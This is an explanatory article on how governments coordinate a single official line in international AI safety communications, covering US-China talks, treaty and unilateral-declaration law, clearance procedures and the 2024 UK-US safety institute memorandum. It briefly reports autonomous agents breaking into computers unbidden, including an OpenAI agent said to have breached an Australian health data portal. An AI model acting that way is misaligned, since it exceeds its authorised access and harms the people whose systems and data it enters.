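# How governments coordinate a single official position in international AI safety communications

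## What an official position on AI risk is, and who sends the messages

An official position is what a government has authorised its representatives to say to other governments on a subject. Governments have long had official positions on tariffs and fishing grounds, but those on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. The United States and China held their first high-level talks on those risks in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and sent officials to a further meeting in Switzerland in 2024. That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

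The risks include models that make it easier to write malicious software or build a chemical weapon, and autonomous programs, known as agents, that break into computers without being told to. Such break-ins already cross borders. Australia has said that an agent from the American company OpenAI breached a government health data portal, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government broadcaster Voice of America.

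International law treats a state as a single actor and counts as its own the acts of all state organs, including ministries, the legislature, courts and local governments. Only some of these organs help decide the official position. Several are free to ignore it, and a court may be required to do so.

### Four kinds of message

In a statement of policy, a government says what it thinks or intends to do. For example, the foreign minister of Ruritania, an invented country, might say at a conference: "We believe companies should test powerful models for hacking skills before selling them." Ruritania could change this position the next year without breaking a promise. Such statements can be somewhat vague, as long as other officials don't contradict them to the same audience. To prevent contradictions, governments set rules on who may speak. Under the State Department's *Review of official and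 personal capacity public communications* (2026), American diplomats who speak publicly in an official capacity must keep to US policy and get approval first, which can take five working days for a speech and two for a social media post. These rules do not apply to messages between governments or to the department's internal channel for dissent.

A commitment is a government's promise to act in a certain way, such as "Ruritania will keep AI out of any decision to launch its missiles if its neighbour does the same." The speaker needs the authority to make the promise and to hold others at home to it. If the Ruritanian army has never heard of the promise, the neighbour gains very little from it. Commitments therefore require the most unity of the four.

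A shared evaluation result is a finding about a model, such as "Our laboratory set it fifty hacking tasks and it finished thirty-one without help." The receiving government wants to know what the testers found, which may differ from what the sending government hoped they would find. Too much unity does harm here, because the result is useless to recipients if the trade ministry can get thirty-one changed to twelve. The testers therefore need scientific independence from the rest of the government. Governments can also share methods without sharing results, which is easier. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected to swap "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence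 Incidents* (2026) reports the same plan. Neither article mentions sharing test results.

An incident notification is an official warning from one government to another about an event involving an AI system, for example: "At 03:10 an AI agent running on servers here entered the network of your largest hospital. We are trying to stop it. Ring this number." It is different from a company's report to its own regulator, though the government may learn of the event from such a report. A notification must be sent quickly, and it can help protect the hospital even if some details are wrong. The usual clearance process slows it down, because the ministries and agencies concerned normally have to approve a text before officials send it abroad. The State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023) let the responsible bureau skip the normal approvals in an emergency, provided that it answers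 for doing so and promptly tells the offices it left out.

One document often mixes these kinds. A promise to send warnings is a commitment, and each warning that follows is a notification. A government can keep its contact details up to date for years and still break the promise by failing to send a warning when one is needed.

### Who sends them, and what they want

National leaders normally want to end a meeting with something to announce and a relationship good enough for another meeting. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, but left others to decide what it would cover. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced the agreement a few days later, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He added the policy that the "two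 leading AI powers" should work together on developing and governing the technology. This is typical foreign ministry work. Diplomats look after the wording and the relationship as a whole, and would usually like to see other departments' messages before they are sent.

Technology, commerce and finance ministries have narrower aims abroad, such as markets for their companies, secure chip supplies and technical standards that suit domestic industry. They may also end up running the diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Bessent, who will probably lead the American side in the US-China talks planned for September 2026, both work outside the State Department. Shortly before the talks, Kratsios said he had met China's science and technology minister at a G20 gathering in North Carolina. In the same week, Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at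 a G20 finance meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff want reliable measurements, and they can compare methods with other countries' institutes. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When the department announced the first change of name, it also gave the centre a list of tasks, which MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. They included evaluating "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A foreign institute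 that receives a CAISSI evaluation of a Chinese model can fairly ask how separate the testing is from the advocacy, although nothing in the list shows that a result is slanted.

Intelligence and cyber agencies want early warning of threats and to keep their sources secret, so they prefer to talk privately with close allies. Even other parts of their own state may not see what they have agreed. The US executive must report important non-binding arrangements with foreign parties to Congress, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) exempts those that rest on defence or intelligence authorities. Regulators, whose work is more public, want foreign companies to obey domestic rules and need their foreign counterparts' help to get documents and evidence.

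Legislatures mostly address voters at home, but foreign embassies also read their bills. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has co-sponsored a bill to ban the development of AI that surpasses humans, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. An embassy that reported this bill as American policy would badly mislead its government. Courts normally decide the case in front of them without trying to influence other countries, but a ruling can still undermine a promise that a minister made abroad.

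Finally, states and provinces seek trade and investment abroad. The United Kingdom has signed memoranda of understanding on trade and investment with individual US states. Its Department for Business and Trade describes them as not legally binding and separate from British work with the federal government. A governor who signs one is communicating with a foreign government but not speaking for the United States.

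### Promises on paper

An agreement is binding if breaking it violates international law, whatever its title. A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. Most summit declarations and memoranda of understanding are political commitments. The lawyer Duncan Hollis drew up guidelines on telling the two apart for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States. His report, *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (2020), lists the usual signs: treaties have "parties" who "shall" do things, while political commitments have "participants" who "should" or "intend to" do them.

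These are only hints. Under American regulations, as for Hollis, a document's substance matters more than its title, and usage varies even within one government. The US Department of Energy's internal directives, for example, define *International Agreement* to include both binding and non-binding texts. Governments also apply different tests. Some look for what the authors intended, while others go by the text and its context. Hollis pointed out that two governments can therefore leave the same negotiation with one believing it has a treaty and the other a political commitment. He recommends stating the document's status in the document itself.

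A vague promise is less likely to be legally binding. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is not specific enough to bind anyone. An undertaking to "exchange views on risks and benefits", the phrase both governments used for the US-China dialogue on AI, seems hardly more enforceable. Non-binding texts can still matter a good deal. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an amended US statute that now requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of certain non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. The implementing rules cover non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy.

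Governments use clearance, an approval process that emergency warnings may skip, to try to ensure that the whole government supports an official position. A lead agency drafts the position after consulting the others and is responsible for it. Within the State Department, a single "action office" has this role, and any office with a substantial interest can agree or dissent. If the drafters cannot resolve a dissent, they must send it with the proposal to someone senior to both sides. The department also warns its staff against requiring too many approvals, because "the results can be as bad as if no coordination had been attempted."

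A contact point is the single office a government designates to send and receive official notices on a subject. Health law calls it a national focal point. Foreign officials then don't have to guess which agency to call. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue for building such communications before a crisis.

After a meeting or call, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Avtar Singh Bhasin, a former head of the Indian foreign ministry's historical division, told ThePrint that governments publish what is convenient and leave out the rest. When President Joe Biden telephoned Vladimir Putin in January 2021, for example, the Kremlin's readout omitted Biden's warning about a suspected Russian hacking operation, as VOA noted in a fact-check. The American and Chinese accounts of the May 2026 summit in Beijing differed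 in the same way. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) argues that both governments used the word "stability", but Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

The American and Chinese readouts of September 2026 use different terms for AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both. That month, Trump had signed an order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and to stop acknowledging the older term. The difference is harmless for now, because the order gives SI the meaning that AI already has in federal law,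 as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and the order gives officials 60 days to work on a possible new definition. If they choose a narrower one, Washington and Beijing could end up having promised to warn each other about different things.

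### Disagreement, contradiction and change of policy

Disagreement inside a government is normal, and clearance exists to deal with it. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. This disagreement is over who directs the testers, and it matters to other governments only if it affects what the testers tell them.

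Two organs of a state contradict each other when they make statements to foreigners that the state cannot honour together. A difference in tone is not enough. In the run-up to Trump's visit to Beijing, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery that helped Iran, and the Treasury sanctioned several refineries for buying Iranian oil. Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor as an alleged agent of Beijing. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) contrasted these actions with the summit's friendly tone. But a government can punish a refinery and open talks on AI accidents in the same week, and carry out both. Even the Kratsios memo, the only item about AI, is compatible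 with such talks. It would contradict an American promise to share model technology with China, but no one had made that promise.

When a government changes policy, the new position replaces the old one, and the two need never apply at the same time. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks with China but found them uninterested. By May 2026, a senior official in the Trump administration was telling reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. The newspaper attributed the reversal to alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Sullivan is not a neutral witness to his successors' attitude, but the official's remark supports the view that their position changed.

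When officials from one government contradict each other, it can be hard to tell from abroad whether they disagree, have made incompatible promises, or are repeating an old position because the new one hasn't reached every ministry. A foreign government most needs to know whether the contradiction damages a commitment or is harmless or even useful. A court ruling that blocks what a minister promised can hurt everyone who relied on the promise. A safety institute also contradicts its minister when it publishes a result the minister dislikes, but foreign testers may trust its next result more because of it.

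## Establishing who can speak for a state and bind it

A contradiction can damage a commitment only if the person who made the commitment had the authority to do so. Suppose Ruritania's science minister tells a neighbouring country's ambassador, "We will report every serious AI incident to you within 24 hours." The neighbour's lawyers would first check whether the minister's words bind Ruritania under international law, then work out whose conduct could break the promise. They would consider Ruritania's own rules last, because a foreign government can often hold a country to a promise even if its officials broke domestic rules to make it.

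### Signing a treaty

Most of the rules on who can act for a state are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as customary law. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation" (text hosted by UNHCR).

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign any treaty for their countries without proving their authority. Ambassadors can agree the wording of a treaty with the host government, but their post alone doesn't authorize them to bind their country to it. Other people need "full powers", a document in which the state names them and sets out what they may do, unless the countries' practice or the circumstances show that the countries didn't intend to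 require one. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

Ruritania's science minister therefore can't sign a treaty on incident reports just because she holds that office. This rarely causes trouble, because the neighbouring state's lawyers can ask to see her full powers before the ceremony.

A harder case arises when the right person signs and the government later finds that its constitution required parliament's approval. Article 46 lets a state escape a treaty on this ground only if the violation was "manifest" and concerned a domestic rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that a maritime boundary agreement its head of state had signed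 in 1975 was invalid because its Supreme Military Council had never ratified it. The court accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental. But it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the country has at least publicised it properly, and that governments have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional law.

This protects the neighbour if Ruritania's president signs. It probably protects the neighbour less if the science minister signs, because nobody is entitled to assume that she can sign treaties.

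Officials can also make a treaty without intending to. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The ICJ held in 1994 that his intentions did not matter, because the minutes listed commitments the two governments had consented to. Delegates to an AI dialogue who sign an agreed record of the day's discussion run the same risk, so they have good reason to follow Hollis's advice and state the document's legal status in its text.

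### Making a promise out loud

A state can also bind itself by a statement, without a signature and sometimes without getting anything in return. The oldest of the leading cases is *Eastern Greenland*. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat asked Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, not to object to Danish sovereignty over the whole of Greenland. Ihlen replied eight days later that Norway would not make any difficulties. In 1931 Norway announced that it was occupying part of the east coast. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, ruled in 1933 that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because he was foreign minister, the subject fell within his job, and he was replying to another government's official request.

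The ICJ went further in the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974). Australia and New Zealand had sued France to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. While the cases were in progress, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held that these statements legally bound France, although it had negotiated with nobody and no government had accepted the offer. The judges gave most weight to the president's words, but also counted those of the defence and foreign ministers. Many lawyers have doubted that France, which refused to take part in the proceedings, meant to bind itself.

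The court has since been more careful. In 1986 a chamber of the ICJ considered an interview in which Mali's president said his country would accept a commission's ruling on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, wherever the line fell. The chamber declined to treat this as a legal promise because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. France, by contrast, had no single partner for such an agreement in 1974. The same reasoning applies to most remarks about bilateral AI talks. Washington and Beijing, for example, could sign an agreement if they wanted a binding duty to warn each other.

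None of these cases involved a technology minister, but *Armed Activities* (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Rwanda, 2006) involved a comparable one, Rwanda's justice minister. She had told the UN Commission on Human Rights that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. Congo argued that her statement removed Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention, which was an obstacle to Congo's case. Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind it in this way. The ICJ did not rule out that she could, saying that ministers with technical portfolios, and even some officials, may increasingly be able to bind the state by statements within their own field. It still rejected Congo's argument, because the minister had named no particular treaty and given no definite date.

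In 2006, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, summarised this case law in its Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. The principles are not a treaty. Under them, a public declaration can bind a state if it shows an intention to be bound and comes from someone with the power to make it. Its terms must be clear and specific, and any doubtful terms should be read narrowly. The state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily, especially if others have relied on it.

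Ruritania's science minister named a deadline and spoke about her own subject, so her promise is more likely to bind Ruritania than the Rwandan promise was to bind Rwanda. But she did not define "serious" and she made the promise privately, so a cautious neighbour would ask for it in writing. Bessent's remark that he expected to exchange best practices with China is much weaker, because expecting to do something is not a commitment to do it.

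A leader who has the authority to bind a state does not do so if the wording of a statement is too weak. Biden and Xi both had that authority when they met in Peru in 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, so the statement looks like a political commitment rather than a legally binding one.

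### Answering for organs that cannot promise

A state can breach its obligations through the conduct of almost anyone who works for it, even though very few people can create those obligations. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001) set out when a state is responsible for such conduct. They aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats the main articles as customary law. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of all its organs, including courts and provincial governments. Under Article 7, it remains responsible when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, if they were acting in an official capacity.

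Suppose Ruritania's president signs a binding agreement to keep foreign test results secret. A junior analyst at the Ruritanian safety institute then disobeys orders and emails a confidential result to a trade official, who passes it to a local company. Ruritania has broken its promise, even though neither official could have signed the agreement and the president may have known nothing about the email. If the analyst had instead stolen the file and sold it for her own profit, Ruritania could argue that she had acted as a private person, though it might still have to explain why its security was so poor.

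The difference between the two sets of rules makes sense for a foreign government, which wants a short list of people who can make a promise so that it can be sure who they are. Once it has the promise, it doesn't want the other state to excuse a breach by blaming another department. The ICJ applied this to the United States in the case of Walter LaGrand, a German national on death row in Arizona. In 1999 the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay his execution while it heard Germany's complaint, and said that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international obligations. Arizona executed him the same day. In 2001 the court held that the United States had breached the order, even though no governor can make a treaty for the country.

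A state commits a wrong only if conduct attributed to it also breaches an obligation. Political commitments are not binding, but an institute that ignores one can still breach a binding rule, such as a treaty on classified information.

Companies are generally outside these rules. OpenAI isn't an American state organ, so the intrusion into an Australian health portal was not an act of the United States merely because an American company built the agent. It would be one if the government had directed or controlled the operation, or later adopted it as its own. The ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that knew about such an intrusion and did nothing might breach that duty, though governments disagree about how far the duty extends to computer networks.

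### Getting permission at home

In the United States, officials who want to negotiate or sign a binding agreement must use the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. They write to the Secretary of State, or to a senior official acting for the secretary, for authority to negotiate, sign or do both. They attach any draft text and a memorandum from the department's lawyers explaining the legal basis. By law, no agency may conclude an international agreement without consulting the Secretary of State first.

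Non-binding documents don't need Circular 175 authority, but the significant ones now fall under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress amended in December 2022. Since September 2023, the executive has had to report them to Congress every month. Agencies that conclude agreements must also appoint a chief international agreements officer, which makes it less likely that a small office will sign a document and fail to report it. Congress receives the text, but the act gives it no veto. What a president may promise without Congress is a separate constitutional question.

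Britain's controls are lighter, at least for memoranda. Under the UK government's *UK Treaties* guidance, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding treaties even when another department leads the negotiations. A 2010 act requires the government to lay before Parliament, for 21 sitting days, most treaties that need ratification. Neither rule covers a memorandum that both sides intend to be non-binding. According to the Inner Temple Library, which serves London barristers, Britain does not publish its memoranda or register them at the UN.

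The British system depends on other states understanding that a memorandum is not legally binding, and not all of them do. According to a Council of Europe table of treaty language, some states use the same title for binding texts and others avoid it. British drafters therefore also avoid treaty verbs. Their memoranda "come into operation" rather than "enter into force", and the participants "jointly decide" rather than "mutually agree". This wording has not always prevented disagreement, even with Britain's closest ally, the United States. In 1994, John McNeill, a Pentagon lawyer, described in the *American Journal of International Law* how Washington had regarded a number of defence memoranda with London as binding while London regarded them as political commitments.

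Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy, where other office-holders do so. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, largely decides what the Commission may agree to. For a binding agreement, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Council to authorise the talks, usually on the Commission's recommendation. The Council then decides whether the Union signs and, after asking the European Parliament for its consent or opinion, whether it concludes the agreement. The EU followed this route with the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council of the EU authorised signature in August 2024, and the Commission signed in Vilnius about a week later.

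In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission needed the Council's approval to sign a non-binding addendum with Switzerland. Switzerland had promised in a memorandum to pay towards reducing economic inequality in the enlarged EU, and when Croatia joined in 2013, the Commission signed the addendum to cover it without going back to the Council. The Commission argued that the Council had already approved the main points and that signing was part of representing the Union. The court held that deciding to sign even a non-binding text means weighing the Union's interests in its relations with another country, which is policymaking and belongs to the Council. It annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a proper one could replace it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models under the EU's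 AI Act, should therefore be wary of signing a policy memorandum with a foreign safety institute on its own. There is more room to argue that it could sign a purely administrative arrangement, such as one on how to format test data.

EU member states are also limited in what they can propose on their own. In 2005, Sweden alone proposed a worldwide ban on PFOS, a long-lasting industrial chemical, under an international convention. The EU's members were still discussing which chemicals to put forward and had held back on PFOS. The Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07, 2010) that Sweden had broken its duty of sincere cooperation. The EU had made no formal decision against the proposal, but it had a common strategy, and Sweden had split the Union's representation by departing from it. On this reasoning, a member state could break EU law by proposing an international ban on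 some class of AI model if its EU partners had agreed to wait.

Foreign governments can mostly leave such disputes to the EU. The Commission signed a competition agreement with the United States in 1991, and three years later the Court of Justice held that the Commission had lacked the power to conclude it. But the court also said that the agreement bound the European Community, then the EU's legal person, and that the Community could be liable for failing to perform it. An official's lack of authority at home matters a great deal to that official, but it sometimes has no effect on the promise a foreign government received.

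China's arrangements are more centralised. Its Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, places foreign relations under Communist Party leadership and makes a central party body responsible for setting and coordinating policy. The president represents the country, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties, and the legislature's standing committee ratifies the important ones. The foreign ministry guides and coordinates the foreign dealings of other departments and localities, and provinces may act only within the authority the centre gives them. However, a separate 1990 law allows a single department to make an agreement in its own name.

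A foreign official can't learn from the law which Chinese body has settled a particular question, since the party does much of this in private. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention doesn't list party posts, so even a powerful party official needs full powers or a suitable state office to bind China. Wang Yi, for instance, ran the office of the party's foreign affairs commission for several months in 2023 before he returned as foreign minister and held both posts.

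### Memoranda between agencies

Safety institutes seldom make treaties. They prefer memoranda between the agencies that will do the work, setting out what they intend to do together. These are quick to draft, and the people who write them understand the testing.

An agency usually has no separate existence in international law, so it can't make a treaty that binds only itself. If its memorandum is a treaty, the whole state is bound. US regulations therefore treat an agency-level agreement as an international agreement whenever it meets the usual tests, so the Commerce Department can't avoid consulting the State Department by having its testing centre sign. If the memorandum is non-binding, the agency can promise its own effort, but it has no power to promise that the intelligence services will declassify a result or that the customs office will let a server through.

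Australia lets agencies write their own memoranda under supervision. Guidance from the foreign ministry, DFAT, makes the agency responsible for drafting and negotiating, but requires it to consult both the treaty lawyers and the diplomats who handle relations with the country concerned. They can spot problems the agency might miss, such as a "shall" that turns the text into a treaty or a promise that another ministry will refuse to keep. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a memorandum that Australia and the UK have since signed on cooperation between their institutes. The Australian institute was still being set up when the overview appeared, so the government had promised cooperation on its behalf before it was fully established.

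### Checking the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety. It covers work between the two countries' safety institutes, but the agreement is between the countries themselves. Donelan told Parliament that she and Raimondo had signed "on behalf of the UK and the US" (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

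Neither Raimondo nor Donelan could sign a treaty by virtue of her office. *Armed Activities* could support an argument that they could still bind their countries, because AI testing was squarely within both portfolios. The American institute belonged to Raimondo's department and the British one to Donelan's. If the two governments had wanted a treaty, they would normally have given both ministers full powers, but neither government's announcement mentions this.

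The British government published only a summary of the memorandum. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the "partners intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, work together on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information across their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter here because the institutes get much of their access to unreleased models through agreements with the companies that make them. If a company's confidentiality terms required it, an institute could withhold a result from the other government and still comply with the memorandum.

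The announcement in Washington was less guarded. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said that the partnership would "take effect immediately" and that the two countries had "committed" to forming similar partnerships with others. If this were the only evidence, a lawyer could argue that the governments meant to bind themselves, although courts know that press officers favor firm verbs.

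The memorandum is almost certainly a political commitment, not a legally binding one. Its summary describes intentions throughout, the joint test is the only item whose completion could be checked, and Britain normally uses the title for non-binding texts. A little doubt remains because the summary does not state the legal status and the United States sometimes gives the same title to binding agreements. The two governments made the legal status explicit in their next memorandum on technology, which they signed in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain states that it does not create "any legally binding obligations" and that it commits neither side to spending money.

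If the 2024 text is non-binding, the other checks are fairly easy to pass. If someone at the British institute leaked an American test result, the leak would count as British conduct, but it would not breach a treaty unless another agreement covered the material. Donelan did not need the Foreign Secretary to conclude the memorandum or Parliament to consider it, though she informed Parliament two weeks later. Raimondo did not need Circular 175 authority, but the new reporting rules had applied for half a year, so the executive had to send the text to Congress if it expected a significant effect on foreign policy. EU and Chinese law did not apply, but a European commissioner in Donelan's place would have needed the Council's approval first.

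It is harder to say whether the memorandum still operates, because both signatories have left office, both institutes have new names, and Donelan's old department no longer exists. The UK government redistributed the department's functions and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to its July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. These changes do not end a promise between governments, because the state remains the same when ministers or departments change. But successors can continue a political commitment or drop it.

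There is good evidence that the cooperation outlived the people who started it. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were working with both institutes on the safeguards in their models. The Chequers memorandum lists "advancing the partnership" between the institutes among its aims and again names the exchange of staff. It leaves the governments' existing agreements unchanged, so it doesn't appear to replace them. But it was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, so it is poor evidence of what the institutes were doing. A written answer from March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is better evidence. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said that the British institute "has agreements in place" with its American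 counterpart, but did not say which agreements.

In autumn 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying Politico, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. The Commerce Department, which signed the 2024 memorandum, has no authority over that office. British officials could fairly complain that the request went against the purpose of the partnership, but it did not clearly contradict the memorandum. As summarised, the memorandum covers what the two institutes share with each other. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the British institute's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary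 agreements with the companies.

In October, the US government reversed the policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, credited recent conversations between ministers and technology executives, and did not claim that the US had been obliged to change course. The partnership still seems to be active, since Narayan's institute was testing the latest models and working with the US government that month. The American side is weaker, however. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), CAISSI had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The 2024 memorandum is probably still in operation, but only in the sense that neither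 government seems to have ended it. British officials would learn more from the White House than from the memorandum about what the US will share next month.

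## Agreeing one line among ministries and agencies

Before ministers sign a memorandum like the one of April 2024, their officials have to agree on what the government wants from it. Most governments follow roughly the same steps in the same order. They differ mainly in who settles disputes and how often senior people skip a step.

### From draft to correction

Suppose Ruritania's neighbour proposes talks on warning each other about AI incidents. The prime minister's office first names a lead agency. The science ministry knows the models, the foreign ministry knows the neighbour, and the interior ministry runs the cyber centre that would have to take warning calls at night. Any of them could lead, but if two do, the neighbour can take each question to whichever is more likely to agree.

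The science ministry gets the job and drafts a short paper on what Ruritania wants, what it could accept and what it must refuse. The paper proposes that each government warn the other within 24 hours. The ministry then sends the draft round for clearance by a deadline. The justice ministry asks whether the law can force companies to hand over the details. The intelligence service doesn't want to reveal how it detects intrusions. The trade ministry, worried about company secrets, asks for 72 hours. The health ministry doesn't reply. In many governments silence counts as approval, so the health ministry has agreed to the text even if nobody there read it.

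Officials from the science and trade ministries try to settle the deadline themselves. If they can't, the dispute goes up to their deputy ministers, then to the ministers, and finally to the prime minister. Each level usually knows less about AI than the one below it but has more power to trade one ministry's interests against another's. The prime minister chooses 24 hours for attacks on essential services and 72 hours for everything else.

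The delegates' negotiating instructions set out the agreed position, a fallback position and some limits. If another government proposes something outside the instructions, the delegates can accept it only *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval at home. A delegation with no fallback position has to consult the capital repeatedly during the talks.

Ruritania and its neighbour also need to agree on what their terms mean. If Ruritania counts only attacks that did damage as "incidents" and the neighbour includes failed ones, the neighbour will soon suspect Ruritania of hiding incidents. Ruritania's ministries should use the agreed terms too, or foreign readers may mistake a difference in wording for a difference in policy.

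Governments can agree on a readout most easily before their delegates go home. A joint statement is the safest kind of readout, but it takes time. Governments in a hurry can write separate readouts and show each other the sentences that describe commitments.

Even with an agreed line, someone will make a mistake. President Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan militarily, and each time his staff told reporters that American policy had not changed. Foreign governments then had to decide whether to believe the president or his staff. A correction is more convincing if the person who made the mistake issues it, and more useful if it reaches everyone who heard the original statement.

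### Four national arrangements

In the United States, the White House coordinates through the staff of the National Security Council, who usually bring together officials from the departments concerned. The staff refer disagreements these officials can't settle to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members and the president. A president who is interested in the subject can bypass this process. This sometimes makes the American system the fastest of the four, but expert advice may arrive after the decision.

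Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Bessent worked on the US-China incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September 2026 summit. The White House then announced the result. It is much less clear who formed the American position than who delivered it. Congress can question Bessent about it more easily than it can question White House staff, who often decline to testify.

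British ministers may argue in private but must defend the government's decision in public, a convention called collective responsibility. A minister who wants approval for a position normally writes to the members of a cabinet committee, who usually have a week or two to reply. This process is slower than a presidential decision, but it leaves a record of who agreed, and ministers answer to Parliament for what they decide.

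The technology department and the prime minister's office formed the British position for the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, to negotiate with other governments. The foreign ministry played a supporting role, mostly through its embassies.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain refused to sign a final statement that about sixty countries supported. A government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Collective responsibility makes it hard to tell which ministers wanted to refuse. Since July 2026 the AI Security Institute has been part of the Cabinet Office, which also runs clearance between ministries. This should make it easier for ministers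 to consult the institute's testers, but also to put pressure on them.

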